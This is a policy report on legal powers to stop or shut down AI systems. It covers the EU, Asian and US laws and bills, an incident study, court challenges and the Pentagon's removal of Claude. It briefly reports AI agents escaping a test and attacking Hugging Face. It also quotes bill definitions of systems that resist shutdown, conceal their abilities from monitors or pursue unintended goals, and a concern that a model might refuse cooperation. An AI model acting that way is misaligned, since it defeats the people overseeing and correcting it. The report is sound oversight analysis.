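The AI Act uses all three devices but hardly connects them. Article 14(4)(e) requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure, to let the person overseeing the system interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The system must then halt in a safe state, which the Act does not define. The provider describes the oversight measures in its technical documentation and instructions, so in practice it largely decides what counts as safe. Deployers should ask what state the system stops in and test the stop procedure before they depend on it.

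Under Article 26(5) of the Act, a deployer must suspend a high-risk system and inform the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. The article makes no exception for cases where suspending the system would itself be dangerous. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system breaches the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. If the system is dangerous, the provider must also investigate the causes and inform the authorities.

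Articles 79 to 83 of the EU AI Act give powers to national authorities. When an authority finds that a system is risky and breaks the rules, it must require the company to fix, withdraw or recall the system within a deadline of at most fifteen working days. If the company does not comply, the authority must itself restrict or prohibit the system. Article 80 covers systems that a provider has wrongly classed as not high-risk, and Article 81 can extend a justified national measure to every member state. Article 82 covers systems that follow the rules but are still dangerous, and Article 83 covers formal failings such as missing documentation.

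Article 93 lets the European Commission require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

No authority can use the stop button itself, as Perez objects, but an authority can get a similar result by ordering a recall, which the Act defines to include "disabling the use" of a system. The bigger problem is that a system can do its damage before a recall takes effect. Knight Capital's trading router did so in about 45 minutes, while an authority has to evaluate the system before ordering anything and may then give the company up to three weeks.

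Only some of these duties and powers apply so far. EU amendments known as the digital omnibus postponed the duties in Articles 14, 20 and 26 from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts. The powers in Articles 79 to 83 and 93 kept the August 2026 date. Until the duties start, an authority can order the recall of a system even though nobody was required to give it a stop button. The authority also has fewer breaches to rely on, because most of the rules for high-risk systems do not yet apply.

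### South Korea, Vietnam and China

South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization lets the head of any central government agency require developers, providers and users to activate an emergency shutdown "to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies". They must comply unless they have good cause not to. However, the science minister can only recommend that companies build in a shutdown function, so an agency may demand a stop that the system cannot perform. Perez also doubts that the power would work in an emergency, because it belongs to the whole central government and no agency has an organisation dedicated to using it.

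A newer Korean law on AI, in force since January 2026, lets the minister order a company to end a violation. Because the minister can do so only after an investigation, the law does not fill this gap.

Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since 1 March 2026, divides responsibility between companies and authorities more clearly. Under Article 12, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident and notify the authorities. The authorities can also order a suspension or recall when necessary, even if the company has done nothing wrong. Perez considers this the most complete national scheme. Its main limit is that these measures apply only after a serious incident.

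Chinese law focuses on content and services. Under rules from 2023, a provider of generative AI that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, and regulators can suspend the service if the provider refuses to correct the problem or the case is serious. The 2026 rules on human-like AI let regulators suspend new registrations as well as the service, and app stores must refuse or remove offending apps. These measures can quickly cut off the public's access to a chatbot, but they would do little to stop an agent that a company runs internally.

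| Law or proposal | Duty to build in a stop | Duty to use it | Public power to order it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | High-risk systems, from December 2027 | Deployers and providers, from December 2027 | Recall or withdrawal, since August 2026 |
| South Korea, Informatization Act | Recommended only | When an agency requires it | Yes, to prevent imminent harm to life or body |
| Vietnam, Law on AI | Not expressly | After a serious incident | Yes, when necessary |
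| China, 2023 and 2026 rules | No | For illegal content and major security threats | Yes, over services |
| US AI Kill Switch Act (not passed) | Largest developers | When the government orders it | Yes, after a defined incident |
| US AI Emergency Button Act (not passed) | Advanced models | Companies decide | No |
| California's recommendations (not law) | Large developers | When the state orders it | Yes, for an imminent catastrophic threat |

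### Bills in the US Congress

No federal law gives American officials a general power to stop a running AI system, and in June 2026 the government resorted to export controls. The most detailed proposal for such a power is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would cover companies that offer an AI system to others, used more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop it, and earn at least $500 million a year from it.

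These companies would have to maintain the ability to stop a model from producing outputs, end users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. After a "covered incident", the Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps, in proportion to the danger. A covered incident is any of the following:

- unintended behaviour by the system that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million of damage
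- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitor or shutdown mechanism
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

A company that receives an order would have to preserve the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and its operating data, tell users how the order affects them, and confirm that it has complied, which the government would then verify. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and would get a decision within five days of asking, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. It could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days. Ignoring an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

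The bill handles the side effects of a stop better than most existing laws. When setting the rules, the Secretary would have to consider disruption to critical infrastructure, as well as gradual measures such as slowing a model down or moving its users to a backup or an earlier version. But the emergency power would apply only after an incident. A newly discovered way around a model's safeguards would probably not qualify if it had caused no harm.

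The bill's exclusion for testing is also unclear. An incident counts only if it happens outside "structured testing", but the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were taking part in a test. The bill defines red-teaming, one form of testing, as taking place in a controlled environment, so the government could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents escaped. Congress should settle this in the bill's text. The bill also appears not to cover a model that a company uses only internally, however dangerous it is.

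One supporter quoted by the office of Congressman Lieu, the bill's sponsor, argues that developers who can shut down their agents will win customers in higher-stakes markets. This is plausible for hospitals or banks, which have reason to want a reliable stop. It is a weaker argument for a legal duty, since companies would have a commercial reason to build a reliable stop even without a law.

Lieu introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, and it went to a subcommittee on cybersecurity and infrastructure. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

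Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in advanced models sold in the United States but let the companies decide when to use it. On 16 September, Kennedy asked the Senate for unanimous consent to fast-track the bill, but Rand Paul objected. According to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul feared that a broad mandate could reach search engines and software that doctors use for prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study the risks first. Kennedy replied that another study would cause delay.

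Paul's concern is a good reason to define the covered systems carefully, as Lieu's bill tries to do with its thresholds, but a weaker reason to have no rule at all. His objection blocked only the fast track. The bill could still take the ordinary route, but Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that Congress had no timetable for voting on it or on two other AI bills.

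### California and other states

California may act sooner. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order that set up a group of experts to study emergency shutdowns and other safeguards. The order did not require companies to install a kill switch (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, 2026). Two years earlier, he had vetoed S.B. 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down certain models completely.

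The resulting recommendations would use all three devices. Companies would have to develop shutdown protocols, independent experts would verify them, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the state would use this power when a company refuses to act. Companies would also have to demonstrate that they can shut their models down, and Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, notes that a company's own AI must not be able to compromise the switch. A demonstration is much better evidence than a written promise, provided the company tests the stop under realistic conditions.

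An order would require compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people will lose control of a model. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that the order would take effect at once, though the developer could ask a court to suspend it. The state would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the immediate danger passes. California's emergency office would then investigate. Unlike the federal bill, this scheme would let officials act before the harm occurs, which is the main purpose of an emergency power. However, they would often have to act on incomplete evidence.

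None of this is law yet. On 1 December, Newsom said that four lawmakers had drafted bills and that he would issue another executive order the next week so that agencies could prepare, according to CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026). The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to put "real shutdown authority" into law. But bills from the previous session have lapsed, and the new legislature will meet for only about two hours on 7 December, then recess until 4 January, according to KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026).

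Existing state laws are much narrower. California's S.B. 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to report critical safety incidents but give no official the power to stop a model. Under another California law, a provider must revoke the licence of a customer who has modified a system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated. The provider has 96 hours to do this and can keep running the system for other customers.

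Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 requires a deployer whose AI system controls a critical infrastructure facility to write a risk management policy that takes account of recognised standards. A good policy would include a way to stop the system, but a duty to write a policy is much weaker than a duty to build and test a stop. The Act also allows the state to restrict people's use of computing resources only where this is necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest. A company could cite this provision against a broad stop order.

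According to Perez, the voluntary safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI provide for delaying or withholding a model, but none commits the company to being able to stop a model once it is running. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached the company's highest level of cybersecurity risk. OpenAI paused internal work that did not meet stronger security controls and isolated the model, but continued developing it.

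### What stopped AI systems in practice

Perez's incident study helps to show which of the three devices is missing most often. Perez took 1,480 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near-harms, and used 80 of them to develop the classification rules. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex separately classified the other 1,400, and Perez excluded 187 in which AI was only incidental to the harm. Of the remaining 1,213 incidents, 972 involved no stop. In the other 241, the stop usually came from an institution.

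| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| The company's own decision | 76 |
| An agency or government order | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud company cutting it off | 34 |
| An automatic cutoff inside the system | 32 |

The study also examined what could have stopped the other 972. A duty to use the stop would be most relevant to the 340 cases in which someone could have stopped the system but did not. In 506 cases, a technical means existed, but nobody had the legal authority to use it or require its use. A public power might have provided that authority. In the last 126, nobody had built the necessary technology. A duty to build in a stop would have helped only if engineers knew how to build one. In a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, for example, the car's cameras failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky.

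The missing element depended heavily on the kind of harm.

| Harm | Legal authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|
| Informational | 236 | 50 |
| Societal | 129 | 14 |
| Economic | 128 | 11 |
| Physical | 13 | 51 |

For systems that act with little supervision, technology was the missing element in 30 of 35 cases. This suggests that giving officials more power would help less with robots and software agents than with, say, an unfair scoring system. But the number of cases is small, and the models were least reliable at judging how autonomous a system was.

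The two models agreed on 91 percent of decisions about whether to include an incident, 80 percent about what stopped the system, and 60 percent about whether a stop was feasible. Some of this agreement is due to chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The kappa values were 0.47, 0.46 and 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. On the question of what stopped the system, a kappa of 0.46 implies that the models would have agreed about 63 percent of the time by chance, mainly because "no stop" was so common. Perez resolved disagreements with rules fixed in advance and settled the difficult cases personally. Perez also rechecked 24 cases on which the models had agreed, chosen because they were hard or important, and changed five.

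The split between legal and technical gaps is less certain than the 80 percent figure. Perez has no measure of how often the models agreed on the split, which also depends on a rule that classified harms from deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps. A different rule could reverse the result. If all 236 informational cases counted as technical, technology would be missing in 362 cases and legal authority in 270, though that assumption is extreme because not all of these cases involve such content.

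The definition of a stop is also hard to apply consistently. Perez does not count a withdrawal after the harm is complete, so an incident in which a shopping mall docked its security robots days after one hit a child is classed as having no stop. Yet Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests after a fatal crash does count. The sample covers only reported incidents, so it misses many successful stops. Half of the incidents are from 2024 or later.

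### When a stop order goes to court

A court can block a stop that an agency ordered too broadly. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, the US Department of the Interior halted deepwater drilling for six months. Hornbeck, an offshore services company, sued, and a federal district court suspended what it called a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters", because the department had assumed that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that failed.

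The department withdrew the order and issued another with the same effect. The district court held the department in contempt and awarded more than $500,000 in legal fees, but an appeals court reversed that decision in 2013. The original ruling had blocked only the first moratorium, which left the department free to impose another. The drillers therefore could not return to work quickly, even though they had won in court. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. Perez cites an estimate that about 60,000 jobs were lost, although the oil spill itself would have caused some of these losses.

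The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX was easier to justify. US regulators acted within days of the second crash, before anyone had established its cause, but all the aircraft had the same flight-control software. Each aircraft could fly again once it had received specified corrections. Suspending one AI model is similar to grounding one type of aircraft, because every copy can have the same flaw. If officials suspended every model above a certain size, the order would be closer to the drilling moratorium, and they would need evidence that the danger extends to all of those models. Even when an order covers only one model, a deployer that gives it few permissions might reasonably ask for different treatment.

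American safety laws differ in how much an official can do without a court. A workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger can only warn the people there and recommend that the Secretary of Labor seek a court order. Under the Clean Air Act, the environmental regulator can issue an order itself for up to 60 days if going to court first is not practical. The Clean Air Act is a better model for fast-moving AI systems because it allows immediate action but requires the regulator to justify a longer stop.

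Export-control orders are harder to challenge than others because Congress exempted export-control decisions from most ordinary court review of agency action. Even when a company successfully challenges a federal order, the court usually cancels the order without awarding compensation, so the company may be unable to recover what it lost in the meantime.

### Liability for stopping and for not stopping

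A company that stops a service on its own initiative may breach its contracts unless they allow it to suspend the service. Under general US contract law, a company that stops because of a government order usually has a defence, unless it promised to bear that risk. The customer may then have to absorb the loss, and may still owe services to its own customers. A deployer's contracts with suppliers and customers should therefore allow for the same kinds of stop.

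Leaving a dangerous system running can also lead to liability. In US negligence cases, courts sometimes compare the burden of a precaution, B, with the probability of harm, P, times the size of the loss, L. Failing to take the precaution suggests negligence if

B < P × L.

In an invented example, halting a trading agent for an afternoon costs $200,000, and letting it run has a 5 percent chance of causing $10 million of damage. The expected damage is $500,000, so the firm should stop the agent. But if the stop also has a 10 percent chance of causing clients a $4 million loss, its expected cost rises to $600,000, and continuing may be defensible. The firm should still look for a partial stop that avoids most of both losses. Courts do not usually have such exact figures, and they consider what the person could reasonably have known at the time, so a short written record of the reasons is useful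 whichever way the decision goes.

CalMatters reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 to hold it responsible for cyberattacks by its agents. The case may clarify how far a developer is liable for failing to contain agents that act in ways it did not intend.

Employees also need to know that they can stop a system without risking their jobs. Under California's refinery rules, any employee may recommend a shutdown because of a safety hazard, and the qualified operator in charge may order one. On British railways, using an emergency alarm is an offence only if the person had no reasonable cause. The same test would suit AI systems, because it would protect an employee who had reasonable cause, even if the alarm proved false, but not one who stopped a service out of malice. Deliberate misuse is a real problem on the railways, where one British operator recorded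 219 cases in 2018.

Losing evidence when stopping a system can also have legal consequences. US federal courts can penalise a party that fails to take reasonable steps to preserve electronic records for a lawsuit, most severely if it meant to deprive the other side of them. In the EU, a provider investigating a serious incident must inform the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. If time allows, an operator should cut the system's network access, then copy its logs and memory before turning it off.

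### Orders to delete a model

Regulators sometimes order a company to destroy a model. The photo app company Everalbum had trained face-recognition software on users' pictures without proper consent. In May 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) gave the company 90 days to delete any models or algorithms it had developed with the data, because deleting only the pictures would have left it with the software, which was the valuable product.

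A February 2024 order gave the pharmacy chain Rite Aid a shorter deadline of 45 days to delete photographs and videos collected for its facial-recognition system, along with any models derived from them. It also banned Rite Aid from using such systems in its shops and online for five years. The ban matters because a company that has lost one model can often buy or train another.

These deadlines suit unlawfully obtained data, where a few more weeks usually make little difference, but they are far too long for an emergency. Deletion is also difficult to verify, because someone can copy a model's weights quickly and further training can make the copy hard to recognise. Both orders relied on the company's own statement, sworn under penalty of perjury, that it had complied.

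Deletion can also conflict with the need to keep evidence. The AI Kill Switch Act would require a company to preserve the weights after an emergency order, since investigators may need to run the model again to find out why it failed. If a model is both dangerous and unlawful, a regulator should first have it isolated and a copy secured for the investigation, and set the deletion deadline for the end of the investigation.

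## Exceptions that let a system keep running

No general law says when an AI system may keep running after it would otherwise have to stop. In the survey of forty AI laws, standards and policies, Perez found none with a complete account of how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve and when operation may resume. The rules that work as operational exceptions come from aviation, workplace safety, machinery, medicine and AI law, and lawmakers wrote many of them without AI in mind. These exceptions serve four purposes: letting a system finish safely, changing the form of the stop, keeping an essential service going, and giving existing systems time to meet new rules.

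### Finishing safely

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, after two crashes in less than five months had killed 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control function called MCAS, which was conventional software and not AI, had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from one sensor. The order took effect immediately, but aircraft already flying could continue to their "soonest planned landing". The crews had prepared for that landing, and a sudden diversion would have brought its own risks. The exception needed no end date because every flight it covered ended within hours.

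The order also let airlines apply for permits to fly without passengers, for example to take an aircraft to storage or maintenance. The defect was still present on these flights, but it endangered far fewer people.

The FAA lifted the grounding on 18 November 2020, after Boeing had changed MCAS so that it compared two sensors and could no longer overpower the pilot. Before each aircraft could carry passengers again, the airline had to install the new software, reroute some wiring, test the sensors and make a test flight. Pilots also needed new training. Airlines therefore knew what they had to do to resume flying, whereas Anthropic's customers had no equivalent list of requirements when Fable 5 was withdrawn.

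US workplace law has a similar exception for people. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act, a court can order everyone out of a place where there is imminent danger, except those needed to remove the danger, to shut operations down "in a safe and orderly manner", or to keep a continuous process ready to resume without a complete shutdown. The last exception can protect workers as well as production, because shutting down and restarting a process plant is itself dangerous.

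### Changing the form of the stop

EU machinery law requires an emergency stop on most machines but exempts those where it "would not lessen the risk". The device may not shorten the stopping time, or it may not allow the special measures the danger requires. A heavy centrifuge, for example, may take several minutes to stop whether the operator uses the normal stop or an emergency stop.

Another provision lets a machine keep its power on while stopped if its operation requires this, as long as the machine monitors and maintains the stop. A robot arm holding a heavy part, for example, may need power to keep its grip. Both rules are in the 2006 Machinery Directive, and the regulation due to replace it in January 2027 keeps them.

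Both rules change how the machine stops, much as the UN regulation on lane keeping lets a car delay deactivation during an emergency manoeuvre. Neither lets the machine carry on with its work. The exemption from the emergency stop has no end date and in practice depends on the manufacturer's own risk assessment. An AI provider that wanted a similar exemption should have to show that a stop button would not improve safety, not just that using it would be inconvenient.

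### Keeping an essential service going

In April 2025, the White House budget office issued Memorandum M-25-21, which gave US federal agencies a year to apply minimum safeguards, such as testing before use and human oversight, to "high-impact" AI. An agency must stop using a system that does not comply. However, its chief AI officer can waive a safeguard for a particular system, in writing, if the safeguard would increase risk overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations".

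The risk ground has the agency weigh one danger against another, as an exception should. The operations ground is much looser, because an agency can call almost any large programme critical. A waiver also removes a protection while the system keeps running, when the agency should be adding protections.

Article 46 of the EU AI Act lets a national authority permit the use of a high-risk system before its conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements, is complete. The authority may do this for "exceptional reasons", namely public security or the protection of life and health, the environment, or key industrial and infrastructure assets. The permission lasts for a limited period while the assessment continues. In an emergency, police or civil protection services can start using the system first and apply for permission during or after its use. If the authority refuses,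 they must stop at once and discard everything the system has produced.

Article 46 lets a system start early, but an organisation can also use it when it has to replace a failed system during a crisis. The duty to discard the results helps deter weak applications. It cannot reverse everything, since the police may already have arrested someone because of a result.

Medical regulators sometimes advise patients to keep using a recalled device. In June 2021 Philips recalled millions of ventilators and other breathing machines because foam inside them could break down and release particles or gases that patients might inhale. The FDA told people on life-supporting ventilators not to stop or change their treatment before talking to their clinicians. Replacements were scarce, and for these patients the benefits of continued use "may outweigh the risks". Clinicians could consider adding a filter.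 The devices were not AI systems, but the decision to stop using a defective AI-controlled ventilator would likewise depend on what would happen to the patient without it as well as on how serious the defect was.

California's vetoed S.B. 1047 dealt with essential services in a single clause. A developer carrying out a full shutdown would have had to "take into account, as appropriate," the risk that it "could cause disruptions to critical infrastructure". The clause did not specify how much disruption would justify a delay. The developer might not even know which hospitals or power companies relied on its model, especially if they had bought it through another software supplier. To make the clause work, developers would have needed a list of critical customers and a way to keep serving them while cutting off everyone else.

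### Giving existing systems time

New laws often exempt systems that are already in use. Under Article 111 of the AI Act, the duties for high-risk systems apply to most older systems only if they undergo "significant changes in their designs". Older systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such changes. The Act's bans on certain uses, such as some forms of social scoring, apply to both old and new systems.

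Article 35 of Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence gives systems that were in operation before 1 March 2026 a further 12 months to comply, or 18 months in health, education and finance. They may keep running in the meantime, but the authorities can suspend or end the use of a system that risks causing serious harm.

Vietnam's rule is better designed than the EU's. Under the EU rule, a private company can keep an old hiring system running indefinitely without the oversight measures that a new competitor must have. The company also has a reason not to improve the system, because a significant change would bring the system under the Act. The main justification for both rules is that companies need time to adapt, which is fair but is a separate issue from whether stopping the system would be dangerous.

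| Rule | Who decides | What ends the exception |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX order | FAA | The landing |
| US workplace law | A court | Completion of the stop, or removal of the danger |
| EU machinery law | The manufacturer, through its risk assessment | Nothing, unless the design changes |
| M-25-21 waiver | The agency's chief AI officer | Revocation |
| AI Act, Article 46 | A national authority | Completion of the assessment, or a refusal |
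| FDA advice on ventilators | The patient and clinicians | A suitable replacement |
| AI Act, Article 111 | Nobody (automatic) | A significant design change, or August 2030 for public authorities |
| Vietnam, Article 35 | Nobody (automatic), but authorities can override it | 12 or 18 months |

### The Pentagon's phase-out of Claude

The US Department of Defense spent much of 2026 removing Anthropic's AI model Claude, which it had declared a security risk and was using in a war. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports that Anthropic was the only AI company with models on the department's classified systems at the start of the year. On those systems, Claude mainly sifted and summarised large numbers of intelligence reports. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, the former Pentagon official Lauren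 Kahn describes it as more like a chatbot than an agent, with no connection to weapons.

Anthropic's terms prohibited two uses, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Department of Defense, which the government now calls the Department of War, demanded permission for all lawful uses, and Anthropic refused. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) reproduces the announcements that followed on 27 February. President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies "like the Department of War" six months. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to designate the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. He added that Anthropic would keep providing its services for "no more than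 six months". The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day.

Several civilian agencies cut off Claude within hours or days. The health department announced that it was disabling the model and, on 2 March, told staff to find out what depended on it and look for alternatives. The department apparently had no list of those dependencies ready. The Pentagon, even though it was the department alleging the danger, got far more time than the others to stop using Claude because it depended on it the most.

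The phase-out also required the supplier's help. Trump threatened Anthropic with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help, which may have been unnecessary because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already offered to assist with a transition. Amodei said it was a priority that forces should not be "deprived of important tools in the middle of major combat operations", according to O'Brien and Toropin's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* (2026).

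#### The memo of 6 March

The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, set the terms of the removal in a memo dated 6 March (5 March, according to the California court). Units had to remove Anthropic's products "as soon as practical" and within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Counting from 6 March, the deadline was 2 September.

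Davies allowed some use to continue after that. CBS News quotes the condition that exemptions were only for "mission-critical activities directly supporting national security operations where no viable alternative exists". A unit seeking an exemption had to submit a comprehensive risk mitigation plan, which only Davies could approve. *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (Alper, 2026) adds that exemptions were for "rare and extraordinary circumstances". Contracting officers had 30 days to notify contractors, which then had to certify compliance by the 180-day deadline. A procurement lawyer told Alper to expect a "flurry of waiver requests", because few suppliers can prove that no code from Anthropic remains in their software.

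These terms are stricter than those for an ordinary federal waiver, which can be granted even when alternatives exist and without a plan to reduce the risk. But neither news report mentions a time limit on exemptions.

The memo told officials to prioritize systems supporting critical missions, such as nuclear weapons and ballistic missile defence. This is the right order if the main danger is that the model will misbehave. If losing the model is the greater danger, those systems should switch only after a replacement has passed its tests.

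#### Practical difficulties

A source close to Palantir, which hosted Claude on secure military networks, told Scientific American that swapping one model for another was simple. Replacing what people had built around Claude took longer. Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the military uses for intelligence analysis and targeting, contained prompts and automated workflows made with Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. Sources told Reuters, in a report published by Air Force Times, that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software. The head of another contractor estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months, two to three times as long as the phase-out.

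Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March that it would take more than a month even to start replacing the tools used in the Iran operations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

Some staff went back to searching data by hand in Microsoft Excel. Others deliberately delayed the change because they were still building workflows with Claude. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly, hoping that the government and Anthropic would settle. Kahn also warned that people who had learned to spot Claude's typical mistakes might keep checking for those and miss the different mistakes of its replacement.

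On 10 September, eight days after the deadline, the department's technology chief, Emil Michael, said about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models. He said the work on Maven had moved months earlier, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). On 5 October the department announced it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

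But several people familiar with the matter told the BBC that, as late as the week before the announcement, the department was still using Claude for research, intelligence gathering and operations against Iran. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a reprint of the BBC's report, also quotes sources who describe Claude as embedded in Maven. That description is hard to reconcile with Michael's account unless the sources meant an earlier period. The removal took a little over seven months, and the BBC found no clear reason for the delay. No published report says whether Davies had granted an exemption for the late use.

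#### The litigation and the position now

Anthropic went to two courts because the department had designated it under two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked one designation in March and ruled on 27 August that it was unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. Officials had first warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation, but undisputed evidence showed that the company could not access, change or shut down a model after delivering it to the department. The government then argued instead that an update could be sabotaged. Lin left the department free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier. The government also failed to show that suspending the designation for more than five months had done any harm.

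The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, refused in April to suspend the other designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in military decisions during a war, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority found it reasonable to fear a loss of life if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation, and that the law did not require malice on Anthropic's part. The dissenting judge thought the law did require malice.

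The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) criticizes the ruling, partly because Anthropic had already resolved the refusals that the court cited. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

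For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work. Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that when Michael was asked on 20 November whether the department used Claude at all, he said it did not use it for "war activities" or supply chain activities. His answer does not rule out other uses.

### A test for an exception

An exception makes sense only if running the system for a limited time does less harm than stopping it now. The comparison resembles the one between an immediate and a controlled stop, but the reason for waiting is that a fallback is not ready yet. If it will be ready after a time T, continuing until then is better when

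(harm rate of continued running × T) + harm of stopping with the fallback ready < harm of stopping now.

As an invented example, suppose stopping a hospital's system today would cause 40 units of harm, and stopping it once a fallback is ready would cause 4. Running the system causes 0.5 units of harm a day. The hospital can then justify running it for at most (40 − 4) / 0.5 = 72 days while the fallback is prepared. If switching off all but the essential function and adding checks cuts the harm to 0.2 units a day, the limit rises to 180 days.

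This comparison leads to six conditions, all of which an exception should meet.

1. Stopping now is more dangerous than continuing. Lost revenue or inconvenience is not enough.
2. No adequate alternative exists. If a fallback is ready, T is zero and there is no reason to wait.
3. Only the needed function continues. Any other use adds to the harm rate without making the stop safer.
4. The operator adds safeguards. These reduce the harm rate and may reveal that the first estimate of it was too low.
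5. A named person approves the exception in writing. All the figures are estimates, and people who like using a system tend to choose favourable ones, so the person who approves should not be one of its users.
6. The exception has an end date. The harm of continuing grows with time, and without a deadline nobody has much reason to finish the fallback.

When there are only seconds or minutes to decide, a rule written in advance has to replace individual approval. An official could not have signed a separate permission for every 737 MAX in the air.

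Few existing rules meet all six conditions. A waiver under M-25-21 has a named official but requires no added safeguards. Article 111 of the AI Act contains nothing about the danger of stopping a system. Davies's terms for exemptions come closest, although the published accounts of them give no end date.

### An easy case

In a hypothetical example, an AI system is controlling a chemical reactor when the factory discovers that the system's safety certificate expired at midnight. Nobody has found a fault in the system. The current batch needs two more hours, and stopping now would leave a hot, reactive mixture in the vessel, as happened at Seveso. The operators cannot take over manually in that time.

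The factory's exception meets every condition. The system may finish this batch but not start another. An operator watches the temperature on a separate sensor, and the independent safety system stays on. The plant manager, who has no production target to meet that day, signs the exception, which ends when the batch is cool, or after four hours at the latest.

The opposite decision would be right if the certificate had lapsed because the system misread temperatures. Continuing could then do as much harm as stopping, and the factory would have to quench the batch with cold water or use another emergency procedure it had prepared.

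### A hard case

The Pentagon's phase-out is much harder to judge, partly because the answers changed between March and September.

| Condition | March 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping is more dangerous | Plausible for intelligence work, since a war had just begun | Doubtful, since most work had moved |
| No alternative exists | Met on classified systems | Doubtful, since other companies' models were in use |
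| Only the needed function continues | Not met: the six months covered every use in the department | Unclear |
| The operator adds safeguards | Required only for exemptions | Unclear |
| A named person approves | Davies, for exemptions | Unclear for the late use |
| There is an end date | Met: 2 September | Missed by nearly five weeks |

Six months was probably reasonable for the analysts using Claude in the war. It was too generous for routine tasks such as writing ordinary software, which could have stopped or moved sooner with little danger. A better order would have set a short deadline for most uses and made each critical unit apply at the start for more time. This would have produced a lot of paperwork in the first weeks of a war, which is a fair argument for the simpler rule.

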